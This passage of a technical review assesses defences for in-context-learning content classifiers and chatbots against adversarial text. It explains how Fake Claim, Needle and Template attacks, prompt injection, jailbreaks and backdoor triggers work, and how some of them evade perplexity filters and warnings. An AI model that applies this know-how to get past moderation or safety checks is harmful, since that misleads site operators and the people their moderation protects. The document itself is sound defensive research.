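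For sentiment, the shortcut may partly reflect an incomplete task definition. The original instruction does not say how to label a long text that contains one complaint among many compliments. A few such texts labeled "negative" show the model which rule the defender wants. That is a legitimate use of demonstrations, but it means some of the improvement comes from clarifying the task rather than resisting deception.

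### Why the Template attack still works

AdvDemo makes no difference to the Template attack in the table, although He et al. claim in a caption elsewhere in the paper that it brings substantial reductions for every type of attack. They attribute the failure to a structural ambiguity in how the model reads the prompt, which attacked demonstrations do not directly address.

If a model took the fake separators for real ones, it would read an attacked demonstration as two separate demonstrations. The attacker's text consists of a toxic comment that seems to have its label already, followed by a harmless comment, and the defender labels the whole text "toxic". The model would therefore see a toxic comment labelled "toxic", which teaches it nothing new, and a harmless comment mislabelled "toxic". A few mislabelled demonstrations among 32 normally have little influence, so an effect of zero fits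 this explanation well.

If the boundary between texts is the problem, attacked demonstrations should start to work once the genuine separators no longer resemble the fake ones, because the model could then process the fake ones as part of a longer text. He and colleagues tested attacked demonstrations together with randomly generated separators. Against the Template attack, the combination lowered the ASR by 61.5 points on illicit promotion, where neither defence had any effect by itself. The ASR did not fall on toxicity, and it fell by only 1.4 points on sentiment.

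Even the one success is doubtful, because accuracy on clean text fell by 19.9 points. On a balanced test set, this could mean that the classifier wrongly flagged an additional 39.8% of harmless texts. The Template attack gets the model to label a harmless passage, so a classifier that flags many harmless passages will stop many of these attacks by accident. The attack used only passages from the 86.6% of harmless texts that the undefended classifier passed. If the defended classifier newly flags 39.8 out of every 86.6 of these, it would stop about 46% of the attacks even if it identifies the boundary no better, which would account for most of the 61.5 points. The explanation fits the failure of AdvDemo alone, but the combined defence gives it little independent support.

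### Retrieving attacked examples with DARD

AdvDemo chooses its attacked examples independently of the test text. This can work when all attacked texts share a feature, such as a claim about the label. But edits to single words differ from text to text, so the model can learn little about the edits in the next text from three random examples. Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences (DARD), by Yu and colleagues, instead adds attacked examples to the pool from which a retriever picks demonstrations similar to the test text.

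They tested it on RTE with LLaMA-2-7B and eight demonstrations. The procedure is as follows:

1. For every test text, the retriever finds the eight most similar training examples. Without duplicates, this gives 7,293 examples.
2. Each of these goes into a prompt with one demonstration, and three attacks try to change the model's answer: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, which uses the BERT model to suggest replacement words. The 16,206 successful edits are kept with their original labels.
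3. The edited texts join the clean ones in the pool.
4. To classify a text, the retriever picks eight demonstrations from the enlarged pool, with at most one version of any original.

Without the limit in the last step, most of the eight demonstrations were variants of the same few examples, and both accuracy and robustness fell.

Running three attacks on each of 7,293 examples takes nearly 22,000 attack runs before the classifier labels anything, though the defender has to do this only once. Real defenders would have to attack more examples, because they do not know the test texts in advance and so cannot select the relevant examples as in step 1.

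It is not clear what the pool contained, because the reported counts seem inconsistent. Yu and colleagues report 872 test texts, but their dataset list shows 277 test texts and only 2,489 training examples for RTE. The figure of 872 matches the size of SST-2's test set. Even 872 texts with eight examples each would give at most 6,976 examples, fewer than the 7,293 reported, unless the count covers several retrievers.

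The paper compares all three versions of DARD with a single undefended classifier, which uses BM25. Its main results also include undefended figures for the other two retrievers, SBERT and Instructor, which match texts by meaning. The table uses these figures to compare each version of DARD with an undefended classifier that uses the same retriever. ASR here is the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the three attacks.

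| Retriever | ASR without DARD | ASR with DARD | Reduction in points | Accuracy under attack, without and with DARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 | 18.5% → 27.5% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% | 29.7 | 8.5% → 30.7% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% | 10.8 | 12.8% → 20.2% |

Yu and colleagues report a 15% reduction in ASR over the baselines but do not say how they calculated it. Two calculations come close. ASR is 15.55 points lower for DARD with SBERT than for the undefended BM25 classifier (58.53 against 74.08), but this comparison changes the retriever as well as the defence. With BM25 in both classifiers, ASR falls by 11.1 points, a relative reduction of 14.9%. With SBERT in both, the improvement is almost twice the reported 15%, largely because the undefended SBERT classifier was so weak.

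Two controls suggest that the benefit requires edits that have fooled the model, not just any noise in the examples. Random additions left the average attack success rate at 75.7%, slightly above the undefended 74.1%, and random deletions lowered it to 71.5%.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on attacked examples. DARD with SBERT had an ASR about 2 points lower than this adversarially trained version, but their accuracy under attack was nearly the same, at 30.7% for DARD and 30.5% for adversarial training. The trained model has a higher ASR because it is more accurate on clean text, 77.2% against 74.2%, so the same accuracy under attack counts as a larger drop. (The main table gives DARD's clean accuracy as 72.16%, but the appendix gives 74.16%, which fits nearly all the attack figures.) DARD matches the trained model under attack without changing any weights, though most defenders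 would prefer the trained model if they had the resources to train it.

Neither defense makes the classifier safe. Both defended classifiers score about 31% on RTE against attacks that look for edits that change the answer. Guessing would be right half the time, because RTE has two possible answers.

The defence also depends on the original labels still being correct after the attack edits the texts. Yu and colleagues asked students to judge 100 edited RTE texts. The students were right on 82% to 87% of them, depending on the attack, compared with 88% of the unedited texts, so most labels are still correct after the edits.

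Retrieving demonstrations can make a classifier more vulnerable to attacks on the demonstrations themselves. Yu and colleagues report that, even without DARD, retrieval raised the success rate of such attacks by about 2 points overall, but the effect varied by attack. Compared with randomly chosen demonstrations, retrieval raised the success rate of advICL, which edits the words of the demonstrations, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. It lowered the success rate of label swapping by 3.4 to 6.8 points when the attacker had to preserve the proportion of each label. Yu and colleagues tested DARD only against edits to the test text, so the results do not show how well it works when someone tampers with the enlarged pool.

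### Adding explanations to the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also include an explanation of why the label is correct. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2024), He, Wu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *ICL-Evader*, gave language models a small set of human-written explanations and had the models generate more. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2, Vicuna, Zephyr and Mistral on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same. Across eight adversarial datasets, the method did over 6% better than the baselines and also beat prompts that contained only the human explanations.

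Strategies for choosing better demonstrations clearly help on ordinary test sets, but on adversarial ones their accuracy was 8% below that of the explanation method. This is a reason for caution about retrieval-based defences, which are meant to work mainly through their choice of examples.

The word "adversarial" has a narrower sense here than in *ICL-Evader*. The eight datasets are fixed collections of difficult sentence pairs. PAWS, for instance, contains pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning. Nobody adapts these texts to the classifier or inserts a false claim about the label. An explanation such as "the comment threatens somebody, and its statement that it is harmless does not change that" might well help against Fake Claim, since it gives the model a reason that applies to other wordings too, but this is a conjecture. An explanation seems less likely to help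 against the Template attack, because explaining why one passage is harmful does little for a model that ends up labeling a different passage.

### Attacks that the demonstrations do not show

AdvDemo is a targeted defence. He and colleagues appear to have tested each attack against a prompt with examples of that same attack. They mix examples of all three attacks only in the combined defences, so those prompts also include the family of attack being tested. They report no test of, say, Fake Claim examples against a Needle attack. The results also don't show whether the defence transfers within a family. They had written five versions of the fake claim for each task, which differ in how strongly they assert the label, so they could have shown the classifier one version and attacked it with another.

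DARD has the same gap. Yu and colleagues took its edited examples from TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, then tested it against the same three attacks. They did not leave one out to see whether examples from the other two would protect against it. All three replace or misspell individual words, so some transfer among them is plausible. Transfer to attacks that use fake claims or false separators is much less plausible, particularly because models trained on one of these two kinds of attack often remain vulnerable to the other.

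In-Context Defense provides the best evidence that demonstrations can protect against an attack they do not include. Its demonstrations pair plain harmful requests with refusals, yet they stopped an attack that appends an optimised string. But the refusals worked by strengthening the chat model's existing tendency to refuse. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is clean demonstrations, and the 32 that He and colleagues used did not protect Llama against any of their three attacks.

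Attacked demonstrations let a defender respond quickly to an attack they have already seen. Three or four examples were enough to stop most Fake Claim and Needle attacks on several tasks, and adding them takes no training. But somebody first has to notice the attack, which is designed to reach the site as text labelled harmless. Prompt space is also limited. At three examples per family, ten attack families would fill 30 of the 32 demonstrations, so to cover more, the defender would have to lengthen the prompt or drop older attacks and risk their return.

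The choice of model may limit the method further. AdvDemo's results come from Llama 3.1 8B and DARD's from LLaMA-2-7B, both of which are small and, by 2026, old. He and colleagues did not test their defences on DeepSeek V3.1, which performed best when given no demonstrations. A defender using AdvDemo on DeepSeek V3.1 would have to add demonstrations that the model does not otherwise need and accept any loss of accuracy they cause.

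## Warnings and randomised templates in the prompt

Attacked demonstrations take up room in the prompt and require samples of the attack. He et al. also tested two changes that need neither. The first adds a warning that the test text may be deceptive, which they present as a defence against all three of their attacks. The second replaces the template's separators with random strings and targets only the Template attack. When each was used alone, the warning helped in a few cases and the random template in none.

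### Self-reminders against jailbreaks

The warnings come from a defence for chatbots against jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) added a reminder to answer responsibly both before and after the user's message to ChatGPT. Their 580 test prompts combine 58 jailbreak texts with 10 harmful requests.

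| Model | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Share of successful attacks removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

ChatGPT's starting rate is high partly because Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that worked on it more than 20% of the time. Vicuna's ASR fell by slightly more percentage points than GPT-4's, but four out of five attacks that had worked without the reminder still worked with it. Vicuna's developers had not put much effort into training it on human values, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if the model has trained values to be reminded of. This suggests that a warning may not help a classifier much, because nobody has trained a general-purpose model to distrust the text it is labelling.

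Putting the reminder on both sides of the message worked better than putting it on only one side, and putting it before the message worked better than putting it after. The defence also remained reasonably effective when attackers added text telling ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside their message.

The reminder did much worse against a forged conversation. In a separate test, attackers tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from a company's archive. For addresses at the company's own domain, the reminder cut the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%. When the attacker's message also contained a made-up reply in which ChatGPT agreed to cooperate, the rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%. The Template attack uses a similar trick on a classifier, but with a made-up demonstration instead of a reply.

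Xie and colleagues tested how the reminder affects performance on ordinary tasks, several of them classification. Accuracy on SST-2 hardly changed (92.8% without the reminder, 92.9% with it). On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. They suggest the reminder makes ChatGPT more cautious and therefore more likely to answer "neutral". In content moderation the cautious answer is "toxic" or "illicit", so the same tendency would produce false alarms.

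Self-reminders are still used for comparison. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses the 2023 wording unchanged as one of its baselines. The paper is about detecting jailbreaks in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many words at once.

### Warnings given to a classifier

He and colleagues wrote a short, a medium and a long warning, and placed each between the instruction and the demonstrations, between the demonstrations and the test text, or in both places. The short warning is general, but the long one lists their own three attacks, so a defender facing a new kind of attack would have to rewrite it.

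The table gives the accuracy lost on clean text, followed by the reduction in ASR, for the cases where warnings had an effect. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means accuracy rose. A dash means He and colleagues left out the reduction because the accuracy loss exceeded their cap of 5 points.

| Warning | Position | Loss, toxicity | Loss, illicit promotion | Loss, sentiment | Reduction, Fake Claim on toxicity | Reduction, Needle on toxicity | Reduction, Needle on illicit promotion |
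| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Before demonstrations | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Short | Before test text | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |
| Short | Both | −0.7 | 6.8 | −0.2 | 2.6 | −0.6 | – |
| Medium | Before demonstrations | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 14.8 |
| Medium | Before test text | 0.1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 | – |
| Medium | Both | 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 39.4 | – |
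| Long | Before demonstrations | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| Long | Before test text | 0.1 | 3.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| Long | Both | 0.2 | 14.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | – |

The best reduction, 39.4 points against Needle on toxicity, looks like an outlier. The test set has about 500 toxic comments, so this warning let the classifier catch about 197 more of them. The same warning in only one of the two places caught 21 or 61 more, and the long warning in both places caught 11 more. That is too large a gap to blame on which comments happened to be in the test set. It seems to reflect how unpredictably the model responds to the wording and layout of its prompt, and a defender who copied the setting to another task could not count on a similar gain. (The paper's text credits the 39.4 to a warning placed only before the test text, but its table gives 12.2 for that position.)

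The 28.6-point reduction on illicit promotion may be more useful than the 39.4-point reduction on toxicity. Needle was weaker on illicit promotion to begin with, and the long warning removed 60% of its effect there, while the reduction on toxicity was 47% of Needle's effect. Measured from the undefended classifier's recall, the classifier with the long warning catches about 76% of attacked advertisements, and the one with the 39.4-point reduction catches about 45% of attacked toxic comments. Accuracy on illicit promotion fell by 1.9 points. On a balanced test set, this could mean that the classifier wrongly flagged another 4% of harmless texts, or somewhat more if it also caught more unattacked advertisements.

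No warning reduced the ASR of Fake Claim by more than 8.8 points on toxicity or 2.8 on illicit promotion, even though one would most expect a warning to stop this attack, since telling the model to beware of false claims directly contradicts it. Using three or four attacked demonstrations reduced ASR by 57.6 points on toxicity and 43.8 on illicit promotion.

#### Losses on illicit promotion

Warnings lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in 19 of the 27 combinations of task, length and position. The five losses above the cap are all on illicit promotion, where the long warning in both places lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 76.4%. He and colleagues attribute these losses to the warning's length and to inserting it twice. Position seems to matter at least as much, because the short warning lowered accuracy by 7.8 points when placed directly before the test text but by only 0.1 points (one text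 out of 1,120) when placed before the demonstrations.

The paper does not break these losses down into false alarms and missed advertisements. False alarms seem the more likely cause, because a warning would tend to make the model flag more texts, and the undefended classifier already flagged 13.4% of harmless texts on this task. If the whole 14.5-point loss came from false alarms, the classifier would flag about 42% of harmless texts.

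#### No effect on sentiment or on the Template attack

On sentiment, the reduction was zero for all nine warnings against all three attacks. Against the Template attack, every reported reduction was also zero on the other two tasks, even though the long warning mentions extra question-and-answer pairs.

The warnings may have changed the model's probabilities even where the measured reduction is zero. In these cases, the undefended classifier missed every attacked text, and it returns only the more probable label. If a warning raised the probability of "negative" from 0.05 to 0.40, the answer would still be "positive" and the measured reduction zero. He et al. calculate these probabilities but report only the labels for attacked texts.

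The long warning may also be poorly worded for sentiment classification. It describes a harmful statement hidden in harmless text, but a complaint about a film is not harmful. It also calls for caution without specifying which label a cautious reader would give, whereas AdvDemo's demonstrations include the label.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found a similar gap between warnings and examples. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model will process for someone else. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference. Adding a few examples of how to handle such a document cut the ASR from 50–60% to below 5%. Hines and colleagues were wary of this result because they drew both the examples and the test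 attacks from the tactics known at the time. The same objection applies to AdvDemo.

#### What may have held the warnings back

One possible reason for the weak results is the choice of model. He and colleagues list the Qwen and Mistral models they considered as "Instruct" versions, which are trained to follow instructions, but list Llama 3.1 8B without that word. If the main classifier ran on the base model, which is trained only to continue text, a warning would be just more text to continue. A warning might have more effect on a model trained to follow instructions, although it had little effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is such a model, in Hines and colleagues' test.

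Position may also have mattered, because all three come before the test text, which puts the attacker's words closer to the answer than the defender's. In the attack tests, fake claims worked better at the end of a text than at the beginning, which He and colleagues attribute to this closeness. A warning after the test text would be closer to the answer than the attack. Xie and colleagues got their best results with a reminder both before and after the message, but a reminder only after it did worse than one only before it, so the benefit for a classifier is uncertain.

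### Random separators

The second change starts from a different idea of what the attacker exploits. The Template attack imitates the separators between demonstrations, so He and colleagues replace them with strings that no outsider could guess. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a length $\ell$ of 6, 10 or 20 characters, and generate two random strings of letters and digits, one to introduce each text and one to introduce each label.
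2. Decide whether to put tags around the test text. If so, generate a random tag name of the same length, place an opening and a closing tag around the test text, and leave out the string that would otherwise introduce it.
3. Add a sentence to the instruction that explains the new strings and any tags.
4. Write out the demonstrations and the test text in the new format.

Applied to the kettle reviews from earlier, with $\ell = 6$ and no tags, the procedure changes the prompt as follows:

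| Part | Ordinary template | Random template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Review: "Boils fast and looks lovely." Label: positive | q7Rd2x: "Boils fast and looks lovely." Vn04kT: positive |
| Test text | Review: "Quiet, sturdy and easy to clean." Label: | q7Rd2x: "Quiet, sturdy and easy to clean." Vn04kT: |

An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the strings. With 26 lower-case letters, 26 capitals and 10 digits, there are

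$$62^{6} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{10}$$

possible strings of six characters, or about 57 billion. Longer strings add nothing of practical value. The defence does not hide everything, since the paper's example keeps the row of equals signs between demonstrations, but the attack doesn't use those signs.

#### Results

He et al. tested random separators of three lengths, with and without tags, on three tasks. In all 18 cases, the reduction in the Template attack's ASR was 0.0. The classifier caught none of the attacked texts, with or without the separators.

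The table gives the accuracy lost on clean text, in percentage points.

| Length | Tags | Toxicity | Illicit promotion | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | No | 4.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 6 | Yes | 2.0 | 20.0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | No | 2.7 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.5 | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| 20 | No | 4.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 20 | Yes | 3.2 | 18.8 | 0.0 |

Without tags, every loss was below 5 points. With tags, the classifier lost between 13.6 and 20 points on illicit promotion, and He and colleagues do not explain why. The tags may weaken the pattern the model is supposed to continue, because they give the test text a different format from the demonstrations, but they create the same mismatch on the other two tasks and did little damage there.

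The tags are more likely to have made the classifier miss ordinary illicit advertisements or fail to give a valid label (which counts as a mistake) than flag harmless texts. If the 20-point loss came entirely from false alarms, the classifier would be flagging another 40% of harmless texts and would have stopped some Template attacks by accident, yet no attack failed. If the loss came entirely from mistakes on illicit advertisements, the classifier would catch only about 56% of unattacked ones, down from 95.7%.

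#### The claimed 99.1% reduction

The introduction to *ICL-Evader* describes random templates as highly effective against the Template attack, with an ASRR of up to 99.1% on illicit promotion. But the paper's table lists 0.0 for that task in all six settings, and the accompanying text concludes that the defence fails when used alone.

The zero is more credible, because it appears in the table, the chart and the detailed discussion. The 99.1 may be left over from an earlier version of the experiments. It doesn't match any of the Template results in the paper's table of combined defences, so it is not a combined result credited to the wrong defence. Anyone who reads only the introduction will believe that random separators nearly eliminate the attack, when there is no evidence that they stop any attacked texts.

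### Why hiding the separators need not help

Randomising the separators hides them from the attacker, but the attack had worked without that knowledge. In the tests that varied the attacker's separators, no pair matched the classifier's own, yet every pair worked on toxicity.

In the harder case of illicit promotion, attacks using a common shorthand for question and answer succeeded almost every time, while two other pairs did much worse. The shorthand could have worked because it resembles the classifier's original template, or because the model had seen many question-and-answer lists in training. Random separators remove the resemblance but cannot change what the model has learned. When He and colleagues tested the defence on illicit promotion, they used the same shorthand and it still succeeded every time, which favours the training explanation.

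They say that the model over-generalises the structure of the demonstrations, so changing the symbols is not enough. The model learns from the prompt that texts and labels alternate. The attacker's message continues this pattern with a text, a label and a second text. The genuine prompt then ends where a label should come, and the closest unlabelled text is the attacker's harmless passage. The model can label that passage without mistaking the fake separators for real ones.

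He and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. A simple control would add the same harmless passage without the fake label and separators. The Needle attack is a rough substitute, because it surrounds the harmful text with harmless text but adds no labels. Its success generally grew with the number of harmless texts, up to 16, whereas one or two fake demonstrations are enough for the Template attack. This suggests that the fake labels account for a good part of the Template attack's success, though the two attacks differ in other ways.

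Tags should help more than random prefixes because they mark where the test text begins and ends. But they help only if the model applies the sentence in the instruction that explains them, which comes before 32 demonstrations without tags. A base model would be especially unlikely to do this.

### Marking the untrusted text itself

Tags mark only the start and end of the test text. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft compared tagging with methods that change the text throughout, and they call all these methods spotlighting. Each method transforms the untrusted text, tells the model about the transformation, and tells it not to follow any instructions in the text.

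The tests used 1,000 artificial documents containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer entirely. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the task of summarising the documents.

| Method | Change to the text | ASR | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning only | None | Close to the undefended 50–60% | The model largely ignores it |
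| Delimiting | A marker at the start and at the end | About half the undefended rate | An attacker who knows the markers can type them |
| Datamarking | A special character in place of every space | 3.1% | Text without spaces carries no marks |
| Encoding | The whole text rewritten in a code such as base64 | 0.0% | Less capable models cannot read the text reliably |

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. For datamarking, they suggest generating a new random marker for every query, as in a random template, and inserting it at random points instead of at spaces. Encoding needs a code that the attacker cannot reverse. ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is unsuitable because an attacker can submit text that the defender's shift turns into a readable instruction.

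The excellent figures for encoding come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the same paper finds that encoding severely harms that model's performance on ordinary tasks. Part of the protection may therefore come from the model's failure to read the document, including the instructions hidden in it. GPT-4 read encoded text well, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for models at least that capable. The results for datamarking are easier to interpret, because it did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on any of four benchmarks. One benchmark was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, but Hines and colleagues used it only to measure performance on clean text and did not attack the classifier.

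Hines and colleagues intended datamarking to show the model where the untrusted text is, but they admit they do not know why it helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a variant that inserts a marker at fixed intervals. It concludes that the markers work mainly by disrupting tokenisation, the division of text into the short units that a model processes. When the markers split a trigger phrase into unusual pieces, the phrase no longer has its normal effect. Summaries kept most of their quality, but the markers roughly doubled the number of tokens in the untrusted text.

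If that explanation is right, datamarking could disrupt a Template attack by splitting up its fake separators, even if the boundaries had no effect on the model. It could also split up the insults that a toxicity classifier has to recognise. Marking only the test text would make it look different from the demonstrations, as with the tags that did such damage on illicit promotion, while marking everything would add tokens to all 32 demonstrations on every query.

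There are other reasons not to assume that ASRs would be as low for classifiers. In Hines and colleagues' test, the attacker had to make the model abandon its task and print an unrelated word, whereas an attacker targeting a classifier only has to make it choose the other permitted label while still doing its task. The random tags in *ICL-Evader* are delimiters that the attacker does not know. They stopped no attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, while ordinary delimiters halved the ASR for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

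Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Callers learned to imitate the tones to make free calls, and the lasting solution was to send control signals on a separate channel. A prompt has only one channel, and adding anything like a second one requires changing or retraining the model.

Even a perfect boundary would do little to stop two of the three attacks, Fake Claim and Needle. In Fake Claim, the false statement is part of the test text, which the classifier has to read in order to label it. A warning not to follow instructions does not cover this statement, because it only asserts that the comment is harmless. Needle does not depend on boundaries, because its harmless padding is also part of the test text.

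## Filtering, rewriting and voting on the text

A defender can work on the test text itself, by deleting suspicious parts or rewriting all of it before the classifier reads it. The defender can also classify several versions of the text, or use several models, and combine the answers. None of these methods needs samples of an attack. They assume that the attack depends on a fragile detail, such as an odd word or an exact phrasing, that processing can destroy without changing the text's meaning.

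| Method | What comes out | Attacks it should disturb | Attacks that should survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | The text without its least predictable words | Rare trigger words, misspellings, random strings | Fluent trigger sentences, Fake Claim, Needle |
| Back-translation | The text after translation into another language and back | Typos, odd words, unusual grammar | Fluent trigger sentences, Fake Claim, Needle |
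| Paraphrasing | The text in a language model's own words | The same, and Template if the rewrite drops the fake separators | Fake Claim, Needle |
| Rewrite and vote | One label from the original and several rewrites | Anything that depends on exact wording | Anything whose meaning survives every rewrite |
| Randomised smoothing | One label from many masked or altered copies | A few changed words | Added passages |
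| Model committee | One label from several models | Attacks tuned to one model | Attacks that transfer between models |

The last two columns are predictions based on how each method works. Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies of jailbreaks, models that grade other models' answers, or classifiers with a backdoor planted in training, so it applies only indirectly to ICL classifiers.

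### Deleting words that do not fit

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, and an out-of-place word usually raises it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use this to find backdoor triggers. Their filter computes the perplexity $p_0$ of a sentence with GPT-2, then deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of the word is

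$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

Suppose a film review has a perplexity of 300. Deleting the nonsense word "cf" lowers the perplexity to 80, so "cf" has a score of 220. Deleting "lovely" instead raises it to 320, so "lovely" has a score of −20. With a threshold of 100, the filter removes "cf", keeps "lovely" and passes the review on. The defender uses clean text to find the lowest threshold that doesn't hurt accuracy.

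Qi and colleagues tested ONION on BiLSTM and BERT classifiers that had learned a backdoor in training. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 56 points and clean accuracy by about 1. In the case they examined most closely, BERT on SST-2 with a rare trigger word, ONION removed the trigger from 76% of the attacked sentences. The attack still worked on 18% of those and on all the rest, for an overall ASR of 38%. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence. By their figures, BERT correctly labelled about 82% of the clean sentences that lost a word and 90% of the others, though the gap may arise because rare words make a sentence harder to classify.

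Scoring one word at a time works badly when the trigger is longer than a word. ONION lowered BERT's ASR on SST-2 by only 24 points when the trigger was an inserted sentence, because deleting one word from a fluent sentence seldom makes it more fluent. *BadPre* (2021) evaded the filter by placing two trigger words side by side, since ONION usually removed only one of them. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) studied models that generate text and found that ONION missed most triggers that kept the sentence's grammar natural.

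ICL classifiers do no better. Zhao and colleagues tested ONION against their poisoned demonstrations on SST-2, using a short, ordinary sentence about watching a film as the trigger. Across five OPT models, the average ASR fell from 94.3% to 87.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points. The whole improvement came from the largest model, whose ASR fell from 85.2% to 44.7%, while the average for the other four rose by about a point.

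A cruder filter rejects any message whose overall perplexity is too high. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested one against jailbreaks by measuring how often models refused 50 harmful requests. An attack that appends an optimised string of odd characters cut Vicuna-7B's refusal rate to 0%, and the filter raised it to 72%. Against an attack made of readable examples, the model refused 66% of requests with or without the filter. The filter also made no difference against readable examples on Llama-2 and Llama-3. Fake Claim and Needle also consist of ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter has little to detect in them.

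The filter's success against odd strings also depended on the attacker not accounting for it. When Chen and colleagues optimised the string against the model and the filter together, none of the three models refused any request. This attacker had full access to both, which few people posting to a moderated site would have.

### Length, keywords and hidden characters

Some input checks need no language model. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested two on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 jailbreak prompts per model. One blocks messages that match any of nine patterns typical of jailbreaks, such as phrases that assign the model an unrestricted persona. It lowered the ASR from 50% to 35% on Mistral and from 45% to 25% on Llama. The other adds up signs of unusual text, including special characters, encoded text, non-Latin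 letters and mixed languages. It did not change the ASR on either model, although half of the prompts used disguises such as ciphers and altered spelling.

Neither check blocked any of 10 harmless prompts. Ten are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that blocks a quarter of harmless messages would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The anomaly score also seems likely to cause more false alarms for people who write in Arabic or switch between two languages, because their text has some of the features that the score measures.

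Hidden formatting, such as invisible characters inserted into a word, is easier to handle because the defender can delete it instead of blocking the message. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends such normalisation after classifying attacks from a 2024 competition, some of which encoded or split up words. But Persian spelling and many emoji also use invisible characters, so a check that flags every message containing them will flag ordinary posts.

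A length limit would put pressure on the Needle attack. With 16 harmless texts added, a message becomes about 17 times as long. A strict limit would force the attacker to use less padding, but it would also exclude long harmless posts. The defender could instead split long messages and classify each piece, which deprives the padding of its effect but multiplies the false alarms. At the undefended Llama classifier's false alarm rate of 7.6% on toxicity, and with independent errors on the pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless message of 17 pieces would be

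$$1 - 0.924^{17} \approx 0.74.$$

### Back-translation and paraphrasing

Back-translation translates the text into another language, such as German, then back into English, and gives the classifier the result. This slightly changes the wording and grammar and tends to remove typos. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that earlier work removed many triggers that consist of an unusual sentence structure, either by back-translation or by rewriting each sentence with a different structure.

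Zhao and colleagues found that back-translation hardly weakened their trigger-sentence attack on ICL classifiers. The average ASR fell from 94.3% to 93.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The trigger was a plain remark about watching a film, which any competent translation would leave much the same. When the trigger was an unusual prompt format, the average ASR fell further, from 96.0% to 83.5%, but nearly all of that fall came from two of the five models.

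Zhao and colleagues also tried SCPD, which rewrites sentences into a different grammatical structure. It lowered the ASR of the trigger sentence from 94.3% to 67.7%, a much larger effect, but clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 79.1%. That 12.6-point drop is well over the 5 points that He and colleagues allow. Some of the remaining ASR may also come from ordinary errors rather than the trigger.

Paraphrasing by a language model can change a text more thoroughly. Niloy and Rahaman had each model rewrite the user's message before answering it. The jailbreak ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. With 20 prompts, the rise was from 10 successes to 12, which could easily be due to chance. The fall from 9 to 1 is less likely to be due to chance.

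However, the scoring method probably inflated Llama's starting ASR. It identified refusals using a fixed list of phrases and missed those written with a curly apostrophe. In the larger test without defences, this error accounts for at least 49 of the 102 successes counted against Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the content of the same responses, the ASR was 18.4% instead of 40.8%. Niloy and Rahaman call their defence results provisional for this reason. The defence's extra model call raised the average time per query on Mistral from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds.

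If a paraphraser tones down a toxic comment, the classifier labels the polite version and lets the original through. Models trained to avoid offensive language seem especially likely to tone comments down. Chatbots don't have this problem, because toning down a harmful request leads to a safer answer. A faithful paraphraser keeps the toxic content, but it also keeps any false statement that the comment is harmless and all of the padding in a Needle attack.

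Paraphrasing is most likely to work against the Template attack, because the comment, the fake label and the harmless passage no longer look like a list of demonstrations once they are run together as prose. But the attacker's text could also mislead the paraphraser, which might keep the layout or rewrite only the last passage.

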